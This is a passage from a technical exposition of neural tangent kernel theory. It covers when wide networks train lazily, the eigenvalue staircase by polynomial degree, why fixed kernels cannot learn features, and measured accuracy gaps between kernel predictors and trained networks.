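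The criterion κ misses part of this effect. It treats the error as if it lay in the direction that the network learns fastest, whereas the difference between two similar inputs lies in a slow direction. A theorem by Chizat and colleagues does take the slow directions into account. For the squared loss and zero initial output, it guarantees lazy training throughout if

α > 32 ‖y‖ ‖∇f₀‖ Λ / λ_min^(3/2),

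where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix at α = 1 and Λ bounds how fast the derivatives change. With labels of ±1, four times as many examples double ‖y‖. They cannot raise λ_min or lower the other two factors, so the required α at least doubles.

This condition is sufficient, but a much weaker one may be enough for actual networks. The direction of the effect agrees with measurements by Lee and colleagues, who found that the error of the linear approximation rose with the number of examples. More data also magnifies the effect of the initial kernel's randomness. Geiger and colleagues found that the variance of the outputs across lazily trained networks with different random starts grew roughly as the square root of the number of examples. With more examples, networks also had to be wider before this variance began to fall as 1/H.

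### Large steps

According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), whether a very wide network is lazy depends on the learning rate as well as on width and initialization scale. The experiments above provide little evidence about the effect of the learning rate because they used very small steps. Geiger and colleagues, for example, kept the change in any training output below 0.1 per step in their main experiments.

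A network without an activation function shows how a large step can move the kernel. Let

f = (1/√H) Σ_j v_j u_j,

and train it on one example with input 1 and label 0. Its tangent kernel is a single number, Θ = (Σ_j u_j² + Σ_j v_j²)/H, which starts near 2. Substituting one step of gradient descent into both formulas gives the new values exactly:

f_new = f · (1 − ηΘ + η²f²/H),

Θ_new = Θ + (ηf²/H)(ηΘ − 4).

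If ηΘ is below 2 and f is of order 1, f shrinks and Θ changes only by order 1/H. If ηΘ is between 2 and 4, f changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. Once f² is comparable to H, Θ falls substantially, according to the second equation. When ηΘ has fallen below 2, f can shrink and training can converge.

In a network with H = 10,000 that starts from f = 1 and Θ = 2, one step with η = 0.5 removes almost all the error and changes Θ by less than 0.01%. With η = 1.5, the output grows to a magnitude of about 57 over seven steps, and training then converges with Θ near 0.15. In a wider network, f takes more steps to become comparable to √H, but its growth to that size still makes the kernel fall by a large fraction.

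The linearization theorem assumes a learning rate small enough to exclude such steps. In a tanh network, bounded hidden outputs would change the numbers, but the error still grows at first when η times the largest eigenvalue of Θ exceeds 2. A network trained at such a rate can therefore leave the lazy regime at any width.

### Cross-entropy at late times

The squared loss is minimized at a finite network output f, but two-class cross-entropy has no finite minimizer, because the loss on an example with label 1 is ln(1 + e^(−f)), which approaches zero only as f goes to infinity.

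The usual proof relies on a stable kernel keeping the parameters close to their starting values. It fails under cross-entropy loss, because a stable kernel then implies that the parameters move without limit.

In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) turn this into a proof by contradiction for ReLU networks. If the empirical kernel stayed close to its infinite-width limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, every training output would go to infinity, and the weights and the kernel would diverge, contradicting the assumption. So at some time the kernel must differ from its limit by at least λ_min/(2n²), where n is the number of training examples and λ_min is now the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. This bound is only λ_min/20,000 for 100 examples, but it does not shrink as the network widens.

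In their experiments, the drift was much larger than this bound. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons on six points on a circle with alternating labels, and the kernel kept changing over 10,000 passes through the data. The kernel also kept changing over 100,000 passes when they trained a network with 500 neurons per layer on MNIST digits. It remains an open question whether the kernel goes to infinity.

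Training can still be lazy for a limited time. With one example, a fixed kernel and f = 0 at the start, the output under gradient flow satisfies f + e^f = 1 + ηΘt, so at ηΘt = 10,000 it is only 9.2. The parameters have then moved about nine times as far as they would to fit a label of 1 under the squared loss, and a sufficiently wide network can move that far and stay lazy. For any fixed training time, a wide enough network stays lazy throughout, but it eventually leaves the lazy regime if training continues.

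In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove that two common changes to the objective restore lazy training at all times. Their theorems require smooth activation functions, so they apply to tanh, erf and the logistic function.

The first change adds a penalty of (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the initial parameters θ₀. Gradient flow never raises the total objective, so the distance moved stays at or below √(2L₀/β) throughout training, where L₀ is the initial loss. For one example with L₀ = ln 2 and β = 0.01, the limit is 11.8. The second change is label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability. With a target of 0.95 instead of 1, the output that minimizes the loss is ln 19 ≈ 2.94 instead of infinity.

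On MNIST, Plenk and colleagues found that the penalty with β = 0.01 kept the kernel almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks. With label smoothing alone, the kernel changed noticeably before settling. Both results are for the kernel of the outputs before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If the softmax is counted as part of the network, the kernel is not constant.

### Whether "lazy" undersells the change

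*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) objects to the word "lazy". It argues that each hidden neuron may change very little while the hidden layer as a whole still changes, so the features of an infinitely wide network need not be static. As evidence, the authors trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a text dataset and measured how far the last hidden layer moved.

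| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole layer's change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.096 | 0.138 |
| Root-mean-square change per neuron (calculated from the first row) | 0.049 | 0.061 |

The standard theory already predicts that the length of the layer's change stays of order 1, because each of the H neurons changes by about 1/√H. The table doesn't match this prediction either, since the change per neuron rose between the two widths instead of falling by a factor of about 1.7. These runs therefore don't show each neuron changing less at greater width while the layer as a whole still changes, and the two networks may not have been in the lazy regime.

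The paper also proves that the inner product of the hidden layer's outputs at two inputs changes during training, even as the layer widens. This inner product is a sum over H neurons and grows in proportion to H, while its change in the lazy regime stays of order 1. The kernel divides the sum by H, so the change in the kernel is of order 1/H and disappears as H grows. In this limit, features can therefore change in the sense of the proof without affecting the kernel that determines the predictions.

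Chizat and colleagues treat α as a free constant, but their bound for networks with one hidden layer also covers the factor 1/√H, which depends on the width.

The criticism is partly right, because small changes in the hidden layers contribute to what the network learns through the second term of the tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that tangent-kernel training can use a richer kernel than random features do "while still remaining a fixed-feature theory". The word "lazy" is fair for the derivatives, which barely change during training, but misleading for the output, which can change substantially.

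### Checking a small tanh network

Most of these experiments used activation functions that are not sigmoidal, so we calculate κ for a tanh network. The network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the standard scaling, unit-variance weights and no biases. We subtract its initial output and train all the weights with small steps and the squared loss on one input of length 1 with label 1.

The squared length of the gradient is Θ(x, x). Its average is E[tanh(s)²] + E[tanh′(s)²] = 0.394 + 0.464 = 0.858, where s is a standard normal pre-activation.

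For the second derivatives, Plenk and colleagues work out the part that involves only the input weights. Adding the output weights gives each neuron the 2 × 2 matrix

(1/√H) × [ v tanh″(s), tanh′(s) ; tanh′(s), 0 ],

and the norm that enters κ is the largest among all the neurons. Without the factor 1/√H, the largest of 100 random neurons typically has a norm of about 2.0, so ‖∇²f₀‖ is about 0.20. Then κ ≈ 0.20/0.858 ≈ 0.23.

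This value is below 1 but not negligible. It is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the parameters moved in the direction of greatest curvature. The movement actually spreads over all the neurons, whose output weights have random signs, so most of the effects on the kernel cancel. Expanding the kernel to second order in the movement gives a typical change of about 2% during training. Before training, the kernel of a random network of this size already differs from the infinite-width formula by about 10%. The network is lazy on this task, and its initial kernel predicts its training better than the formula does.

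Data that are harder to fit can change whether the kernel stays fixed. The table below gives the distance that the parameters must move, multiplied by ‖∇²f₀‖/‖∇f₀‖, with both norms taken at a single input. This product is a rough upper limit on the relative change in the derivatives, and it equals κ when there is only one training example.

| Training data | Distance moved | Limit at H = 100 | Limit at H = 10,000 |
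|---|---|---|---|
| One input, label 1 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Two inputs 45° apart, labels 1 and −1 | 2.57 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Two inputs 10° apart, labels 1 and −1 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0.33 |

When the two inputs are 10° apart and have opposite labels, the calculation no longer guarantees that the smaller network is lazy. Cancellation may still keep its kernel steady, but we would have to measure the kernel to find out. For this pair of inputs, the training steps also become unstable at learning rates above about 1.2.

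Under the mean-field scaling, α is 1/√H and every limit in the table is multiplied by √H. The limit for the single input becomes 2.3 at H = 100 and 3.4 at H = 10,000, so widening the network does not make it lazy. For a real dataset, the most reliable check is to compare the empirical tangent kernel on a sample of inputs before and after training.

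## What a fixed kernel learns easily, and why it cannot learn features

A network that stays lazy makes the same predictions as a fixed kernel, so it has the same limits. For inputs of equal length, the power series of the arcsine kernel shows which functions the kernel learns from few examples and which require very many.

### Powers of the cosine

Leave out the bias and let every input have pre-activation variance a. The kernel then depends only on ρ, the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Since c = aρ, the arcsine formula becomes

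V = (2/π) arcsin(zρ), with z = 2a/(1 + 2a).

The series arcsin(t) = t + t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + … turns this into a sum of odd powers of ρ with positive coefficients. The table gives each power's share of V(x, x).

| Pre-activation variance a | ρ | ρ³ | ρ⁵ | Higher powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.4% | 6.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 67.6% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 16.2% |
| Limit of large a | 63.7% | 10.6% | 4.8% | 21.0% |

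The same shares describe how a single neuron's mean squared output divides among polynomial degrees. Any activation function is a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, g, g² − 1, g³ − 3g and so on), which are uncorrelated with each other when g is a standard normal variable. The degree-k part of the neuron contributes exactly the ρ^k term of the kernel, so at unit variance 91% of an erf neuron's mean squared output comes from its linear part.

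A random bias adds even powers of ρ to the kernel. If the pre-activation variance is 1 and the bias supplies half of it, the constant term contributes 47% of the kernel's value at ρ = 1, the ρ term 48%, the ρ² term 3% and the ρ³ term 1.4%.

With unit-variance weights and no bias, the tangent kernel has the same powers of ρ, but its coefficient of ρ^k is k + 1 times as large, because the input-weight term (x·x′)V̇ equals ρ times the derivative of V with respect to ρ. At a = 1, the first three shares become 82%, 12% and 4%. In *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022) derive such series for networks of any depth. Their figures for tanh with one hidden layer are 85%, 10% and 3%, excluding the constant term.

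The activation function also determines how fast the later coefficients shrink. Murray and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel's coefficients fall as k^(−3/2) for ReLU, and at least as fast as e^(−(π/2)√(k−1)) for tanh. For erf at unit variance, they fall faster, roughly as (2/3)^k. In the threshold limit, where z is 1, the arcsine kernel's coefficients fall as k^(−3/2).

### Eigenvalues by polynomial degree

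A function g is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue ξ, if averaging V(x, x′)g(x′) over random inputs x′ gives ξg(x). Kernel regression learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Rotating both inputs together leaves V unchanged, so the kernel is the same in every direction. All polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree therefore share one eigenvalue. There are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of this kind. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 of degree one, 5,049 of degree two and 171,600 of degree three.

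The eigenvalues of all the eigenfunctions add up to V(x, x). In high dimensions, each eigenfunction of degree k has an eigenvalue of about the coefficient of ρ^k divided by the number of eigenfunctions of that degree. At a = 1 and d = 100, each linear function has an eigenvalue of 0.424/100 ≈ 0.0042, and each cubic function has an eigenvalue of 0.031/171,600 ≈ 0.00000018. The linear eigenvalue is about 23,000 times larger because its arcsine coefficient is 13.5 times larger and there are 1,716 times as many cubic functions as linear ones.

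### Why degree k takes about d^k examples

*Six Lectures* gives an approximate rule for what kernel regression learns in high dimensions. (*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) is a set of lecture notes on networks in the lazy regime.) The prediction contains each eigenfunction of the target multiplied by a factor

ξ/(ξ + κ).

The number κ depends on the kernel and on the number of examples n. Without an added ridge term, κ is the value at which the sum of these factors over all eigenfunctions equals n.

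This gives a limit that holds for any activation function. There are about d^k/k! eigenfunctions of degree k, and they all have the same factor. Their factors sum to at most n, so each is at most about n·k!/d^k. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, a kernel can learn at most 5.8% of any cubic component. For the arcsine kernel at unit variance, the factors are 99.9% for linear functions and about 4.5% for cubic ones. The cubic factor reaches 50% at about 130,000 examples.

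*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding theorem. Let δ be any small positive number and let d grow. With fewer than d^(k+1−δ) examples, no rotation-invariant kernel method can beat the best polynomial approximation of degree k. With more than d^(k+δ) examples, kernel regression matches that approximation if all the required coefficients are positive. The proof of the lower bound uses the fact that a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, each centred on one training input, and so has the form of a network with n neurons whose fixed input weights are the training inputs.

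The test error falls in steps as n grows, one for each degree. For example, a kernel cannot predict x₁³ − 3x₁ better than a constant until n is close to d³. If the kernel's coefficient for a degree is zero, it never learns that degree. The arcsine kernel without a bias has no degree-2 term, so its error drops near n = d and n = d³ but not near n = d², and it cannot learn x₁x₂ from any amount of data.

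The staircase persists in deeper networks, because the tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights is rotation-invariant at any depth. Finite width imposes a similar limit. With fixed random input weights, a network needs about d^k neurons to represent a general polynomial of degree k. A linearized network needs about d^(k−1), because each neuron contributes d adjustable parameters.

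The high-degree part of the kernel also regularizes the predictor. When n is well below d³, distinct training inputs have nearly zero similarity under the cubic and higher terms, so these terms add almost the same constant to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and little elsewhere. This constant, which is 0.040 for the bias-free arcsine kernel at a = 1, acts like the noise variance σ² in Gaussian process regression. The predictor can therefore fit noisy labels exactly, using narrow spikes at the training inputs that hardly affect its predictions elsewhere.

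The staircase depends on rotation invariance, which convolutional networks lack because each neuron receives only a small patch of the image. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can learn a target that depends on local patches without needing more samples as the dimension grows. A fixed kernel can therefore perform well if the architecture already contains the right features.

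### Smooth and non-smooth activation functions

In low dimensions, a fixed kernel can learn components with degrees in the tens or hundreds from ordinary datasets, and the smoothness of the activation function then matters a great deal. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) proves how fast the eigenvalues fall with the degree k for a wide class of activation functions that are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero.

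Let s be the lowest order at which a derivative of the activation jumps at zero, so s = 1 for ReLU and s = 0 for a hard step. On a sphere whose surface has dimension m, with random biases, the theorem gives the following rates.

| Activation function | NNGP eigenvalues | Tangent-kernel eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | k^−(m+3) | k^−(m+1) |
| Any finite s ≥ 1 | k^−(m+2s+1) | k^−(m+2s−1) |
| Hard step, one hidden layer | k^−(m+1) | Not defined |
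| erf, tanh, logistic | Faster than any power of k | Faster than any power of k |

Eigenvalues that fall as a power of k correspond to a Sobolev space, which is a set of functions with a given number of square-integrable derivatives. For ReLU and other functions with finite s ≥ 1, the space does not depend on the network's depth. For the three sigmoidal functions, the kernel's function space lies inside every Sobolev space, so it contains only infinitely differentiable functions. If the network has biases, the space contains all polynomials, so the kernel can approximate any continuous function. But a target with a kink, such as |x₁|, lies outside the space, and the kernel needs many more examples to fit it closely near the kink.

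Holzmüller and Schölpple also prove that erf and tanh kernels without biases remain odd at any depth. It is unknown whether depth changes the function space of a smooth sigmoidal network in other ways.

The theorem also shows that an erf kernel's eigenvalues eventually fall faster than any power of k, however steep the neuron. In the threshold limit, where the neuron is an exact step, they fall only as k^−(m+1), the same rate as for the ReLU tangent kernel. The eigenvalues of a steep erf kernel follow this slower decay up to some degree and then fall faster, so the steepness limits how fine a detail the kernel can learn efficiently.

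The smoothness of the activation function does not change the number of polynomials of each degree. In high dimensions, where only the first few degrees can feasibly be learned, smooth and non-smooth activation functions therefore give the same staircase, with different constants.

### Inputs that vary mostly in a few directions

Real inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) study a target that depends on only d₀ of the d input dimensions. The inputs have variance r² in each of those dimensions and variance 1 in each of the others. The theorem on sample size then holds with d replaced by an effective dimension,

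d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

If d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and r² = 1, the effective dimension is 1,024, and learning quadratic functions takes on the order of a million examples. If r² rises to 8, the effective dimension falls to 128, and the number of examples falls to about 16,000. At r² = 64, the kernel does as well as it would without the 1,008 irrelevant dimensions, and a few hundred examples are enough. These figures are orders of magnitude and leave out the constants.

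A simulation with these dimensions and a fourth-degree target supports the theorem. The kernel's error curves for different values of r² nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff. A ReLU network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower error than the kernel. Its error also rose as r² fell, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the paper does not explain why. Image labels depend mostly on the low-frequency part of an image, which also contains most of the variance. This may be why kernels perform well on some image datasets.

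### A target with one hidden direction

The gap between kernels and trained networks is clearest when the target depends on one unknown direction w* and the inputs alone carry no information about it. The simplest case is a single neuron, y = φ(w*·x), with w* of length 1 and inputs of length √d.

The power series of V gives a kernel's error on this target, because the share of the target's variance in degree k equals the ρ^k term's share of the series. The next table shows the percentage of the variance left unlearned at different sample sizes.

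| Number of examples | Target is an erf neuron | Target is a hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Well above d, well below d³ | 8.6% | 36.3% |
| Well above d³, well below d⁵ | 1.9% | 25.7% |
| Well above d⁵, well below d⁷ | 0.5% | 21.0% |

A single trained neuron does much better. *Six Lectures* cites a theorem for bounded activation functions with positive slope and three bounded derivatives, which covers all three sigmoidal functions. If the number of examples n is at least a constant times d log d, the squared loss has only one minimum and gradient descent finds it. The mean squared error is at most a constant times √(d log n/n), so it goes to zero as n grows. No kernel of this type can bring the error to zero when n grows only as a fixed power of d.

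For a smooth erf neuron, however, the theoretical gap concerns only a small error, because the kernel already explains 91% of the variance with a few times d examples. Most experimenters would count that as a success. The gap is much larger for the threshold target.

The kernel theorem holds for any fixed w*. Ghorbani and colleagues compare it with an independent result by Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, which allows the number of random features to grow exponentially with d but has an adversary choose w* after seeing the random weights.

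Some targets with one hidden direction have no linear part. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) analyses quadratic targets xᵀBx + b₀ and networks of squared neurons,

f(x) = Σ_j (w_j·x)² + c = xᵀWWᵀx + c,

where the weight vectors w_j are the columns of W. Training the input weights moves WWᵀ towards B. If B = w*w*ᵀ, the network needs only one neuron and has to find only d numbers. A rotation-invariant kernel gives every quadratic function the same eigenvalue, so it has to estimate all d(d + 1)/2 coefficients of B, even though they depend on only d unknowns.

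### How gradient descent finds the direction

The first gradient step already shows how moving the input weights helps. For neuron j it is proportional to

v_j · (average of y φ′(u_j·x) x over the training examples).

If the initial input weights are small, φ′ is nearly constant and the average is close to a multiple of the mean of yx. For an erf target this mean points along w*, so every neuron's weights move along the same line. Sampling noise adds a random vector of length about √(d/n), so w* stands out once n is several times d. If the step is large enough, the neurons then respond mostly to w*·x. Training the output layer is then a one-dimensional regression, which avoids the curse of dimensionality.

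For the target x₁³ − 3x₁, the mean of yx is zero. The coefficient of w* in the gradient is then proportional to m², where m is the overlap of the neuron's weights with w*. Random weights of length 1 have an overlap of about 1/√d, so this coefficient is of order 1/d. The w* term exceeds the noise only when n is well above d³, so a single step does no better than a kernel.

More steps help because each increase in m strengthens the next gradient. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath (2021) proved that, up to logarithmic factors, a single neuron needs on the order of d fresh examples when the lowest degree in the target is k = 1 or 2, and d^(k−1) for larger k. The cubic target therefore needs about d² examples instead of d³. The advantage over a kernel depends heavily on the target and can be as small as one power of d.

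### The arcsine formula with moving weights

The arcsine kernel averages over random weights at two fixed inputs. Exchanging the roles of weights and inputs gives the same integral. If x has independent standard normal entries, then for two fixed weight vectors w and w′,

E[erf(w·x/√2) erf(w′·x/√2)] = (2/π) arcsin( w·w′ / √((1 + ‖w‖²)(1 + ‖w′‖²)) ).

In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla used this formula to analyse a network whose input weights change during training. A fixed network, the teacher, generates the labels. A second network, the student, takes one small gradient step on each new example. Both networks use erf(z/√2) neurons, and all their output weights are fixed at 1.

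Saad and Solla define the error as half the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Expanding the square gives a sum of average products of neuron outputs, so the error depends only on the inner products between weight vectors. With two neurons in each network, seven numbers describe the student's progress: three inner products among its own weight vectors and four with the teacher's. As d grows, these numbers follow ordinary differential equations in which time is proportional to the number of examples divided by d.

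In the solution, the error first falls quickly, then stays almost constant on a plateau where both student neurons have the same weights, halfway between the directions of the two teacher neurons. Finally the student neurons specialise, each aligning with a different teacher neuron, and the error goes to zero.

For orthogonal teacher weights of length 1, the formula gives the height of the plateau exactly. Both student weight vectors equal the sum of the teacher's two vectors divided by √6, and the error is

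(2/π)(π/6 − 2 arcsin(1/4)) ≈ 0.0116.

A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1/3, and 3.5% of this initial error remains on the plateau. The best linear predictor leaves 4.5%, so the network on the plateau predicts only a little better than a kernel trained on a few times d examples.

After this, a kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the cubic part, while the student only needs its two neurons to become different, because the plateau is a saddle point of the error. Expanding the error around the plateau shows that, for small learning rates, any difference between the neurons along the line separating the two teacher directions grows by a factor of e about every 15 units of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The student reaches the plateau in only a few units.

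Random initial weights differ along this line by about 1/√d, so the time on the plateau grows as the logarithm of d. In 10,000 dimensions it is about 70 units. The learning rate must shrink as 1/d because the gradients are noisy, so the total number of examples grows roughly as d log d.

### Mean-field scaling

*Six Lectures* points out an apparent paradox in these cases, where adding neurons seems to make the network worse. One trained neuron learns a single-neuron target from about d log d examples, but an infinitely wide network under the standard scaling cannot learn it from d^k examples for any fixed k.

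The standard scaling causes this, since it makes wide networks lazy. Under the mean-field scaling, the network is

f(x) = (1/H) Σ_j v_j φ(u_j·x),

and its infinite-width limit is not a kernel method. A probability distribution over the pair (v, u) describes the hidden layer, and training moves this distribution. With suitable time units, each neuron moves down the slope of

Ψ(v, u) = −E[y v φ(u·x)] + (average over all neurons (v′, u′) of v v′ E[φ(u·x) φ(u′·x)]),

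where E averages over inputs. The first term rewards neurons that correlate with the labels. The second penalises neurons that duplicate what others already contribute. For erf neurons and Gaussian inputs, the last expectation is again an arcsine formula, so it now describes how neurons affect each other's movement. Saad and Solla's equations describe the same kind of interaction between a few neurons.

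When the target has one hidden direction and the initial weights have no preferred direction, three numbers describe each neuron: its output weight, its overlap with w*, and the length of the rest of its input weights. The equations for their distribution don't become harder to solve as d grows. *Six Lectures* concludes that very wide networks with this scaling learn single-neuron targets from order d examples. It supports this with numerical solutions and an argument for small initial weights, and omits the full proof. (One of its summaries prints the scaling factor as 1/√N for both limits, where N is the width. For the mean-field limit it should be 1/N.)

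The maximal-update parameterisation (μP) extends the mean-field scaling to deep networks. Infinite width alone therefore does not prevent feature learning.

### Whether lazy networks learn features

Feature learning usually means that hidden neurons come to respond to something useful for the task, such as an edge, a word type or the direction w*. In a lazy network, each neuron's output changes by only about 1/√H, so any useful detector must already exist at initialization. The infinite-width Bayesian network has the same limitation, since conditioning on the labels does not change the distribution of its hidden neurons.

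Transfer learning shows the practical consequence. Suppose a lazy network learns task A, ends with the function f_A, and then trains on inputs X and labels y from task B. The tangent kernel is still the same, so the result is

f_B(x) = f_A(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f_A(X)).

Training a lazy network on task B after task A is kernel regression on the part of task B that f_A, the function learned on task A, gets wrong. Starting from f_A helps if the two tasks have similar labels. But if task B is task A with every label's sign reversed, the network has to learn a correction twice as large as the target. If the kernel fails to learn some fraction of that correction, the mean squared error is four times what it would be starting from zero. A network with good learned features would only need to reverse its output weights. If the user replaces the output layer before the second task, as is common,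 a lazy network transfers nothing in the infinite-width limit.

One objection is that features need not be single neurons. Interpretability researchers often identify features that are combinations of many neurons, for example by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most. Small changes in many neurons could add up to a large change in such a combination.

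Some weighted sums of the hidden outputs, Σ_j c_j φ(u_j·x) with Σ_j c_j² = 1, do change this way. If the c_j are random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum moves by about 1/√H. If the c_j are proportional to the output weights v_j, the changes add up and the sum must move by an amount of order 1, because it is the network's own output up to a constant factor.

The usual reply is that such a change does not affect later learning, because it alters the kernel only by order 1/H. Principal component analysis would also miss it, because the variance of the leading components grows in proportion to H.

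A second objection is that random networks may already contain the useful features, since researchers have found subnetworks of them that perform as well as trained networks. But selecting a subnetwork requires the labels, and removing the other neurons changes the kernel. Kernel regression makes no such selection. The arcsine kernel includes all the cubic functions, for example, but in 100 dimensions a particular one has an eigenvalue of only 0.00000018, so learning it takes many examples.

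The first objection, that a wide network cannot learn features, is correct in the infinite-width limit, but the eigenvalues also show that for some functions a network may need far more neurons than anyone uses before the limit describes it. In a layer of H neurons, an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ξ initially accounts for a variance of about Hξ, and training on that function adds a variance of order 1 along the output weights. At H = 10,000, a linear function with ξ = 0.0042 has an initial variance of 42, so the addition is relatively small. A cubic function has a much smaller eigenvalue and an initial variance of only 0.0018 at the same width, so the addition is hundreds of times larger than the initial variance. For the cubic function, the two become equal only at about five million neurons.

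## Measured gaps between kernel predictors and trained networks

Experiments that compare a trained network with its kernel use three measures of agreement:

- Equal accuracy: the two make about the same number of errors on test inputs.
- Equal predictions: they give nearly the same output at each test input.
- Equal representation: the trained hidden layer still rates pairs of inputs as similar in the way the kernel does.

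A network and a kernel can have the same accuracy without making the same predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of inputs can disagree on as many as 40% of them. The linearization theorem is about predictions, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues tested it in 2019 by comparing predictions, using an ensemble of tanh networks. Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which can show that a network's predictions differ from a kernel's but not that they match.

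### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Arora, Du and colleagues published *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, which gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the tangent kernel of a convolutional ReLU network. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the matching finite networks without batch normalization or data augmentation, two common aids that the kernel lacks. Some architectures used pooling, which averages each feature over all image positions before the output layer.

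| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the best network and made 39% more errors. It still beat the previous record for a fixed kernel by 10 points. The gap depends heavily on the architecture. The kernel is almost 7 points more accurate than the network with three layers and pooling, but more than 11 points less accurate with 21 layers and no pooling. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raises the network's accuracy by nearly 16 points, while the kernel's accuracy stays within a range of 2 points.

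The same paper proves that, for any one test input of length 1, the output of a wide enough trained fully connected ReLU network is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the kernel's prediction. The theorem assumes that the network's output is multiplied by a small constant, so that the random starting function is close to zero. The CIFAR-10 results don't contradict the theorem, because those networks were of ordinary width, but they show that this width was too small for the theorem to describe the deeper networks.

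### One network or the average of many

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a more systematic comparison on the same images, again with ReLU. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. The basic version of each network used the squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. The kernel predictions came from solving the regression equations exactly, with a tuned ridge term. The accuracies below are for what the paper calls the NTK parameterization, which multiplies each layer's sum by 1/√H. The more common parameterization builds that factor into the initial weights, and with it the basic networks reached 47.8%, 56.7% and 80.3%.

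| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| One network, weight decay and early stopping | 54.3% | 75.9% | 81.2% |
| Average of 64 networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| Tangent kernel | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| NNGP kernel | 58.6% | 66.7% | 78.0% |

A single fully connected network is 12 points less accurate than its tangent kernel. This is not evidence against the kernel theory, because kernel regression gives only the mean prediction of many networks, and averaging 64 of them closes the gap. Subtracting a single network's initial output from its trained output raises its accuracy by 5.6 points.

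For convolutional networks without pooling, an average of linearized networks reaches 65.5%, close to the kernel, so finite width alone makes little difference. An average of the actual networks reaches 71.3%, and the extra 6 points come from changes that the linear approximation leaves out. A single network trained with weight decay and early stopping reaches 75.9%, and a larger learning rate raises this to 77.5%. Weight decay and large learning rates are both common in practice, and both can take a network out of the lazy regime.

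Part of the pooled network's lead over its tangent kernel depends on how the images are prepared. Even in the basic version, the network leads by 3.6 points, which one might have attributed to feature learning. After regularized whitening, which makes the variance of the inputs more equal across directions, the kernel reaches 83.2% and the network 83.8%, so the gap shrinks to about half a point.

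The NNGP kernel usually did as well as the tangent kernel or better, although gradient descent on all layers should follow the tangent kernel. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which kernel describes a network's training. Numerical precision can also distort the comparison. Lee and colleagues found that, with pooling, single-precision arithmetic began to degrade the kernel's predictions at about 10,000 examples. They needed around 1,200 GPU hours to compute one such kernel for the whole dataset.

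### A width of 10,000 and three times the error

A 2025 critique reports a much worse failure on a problem designed to suit the kernel. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer on synthetic data with 15 input dimensions. They drew the labels, without noise, from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the tangent kernel of the network with one hidden layer. Two thirds of the 1,000 examples served for training and the rest for testing. The root-mean-square test errors, averaged over 50 datasets, were:

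| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between wide trained networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

The trained networks did not make the same predictions as the kernel. The networks missed the labels by 0.207 and the kernel missed them by 0.063, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.144. Regression with the kernel that generated the labels has the smallest possible expected squared error, so the networks could not have done better on average. But this doesn't explain the gap, because networks that had converged to the kernel's predictions would have had the same error.

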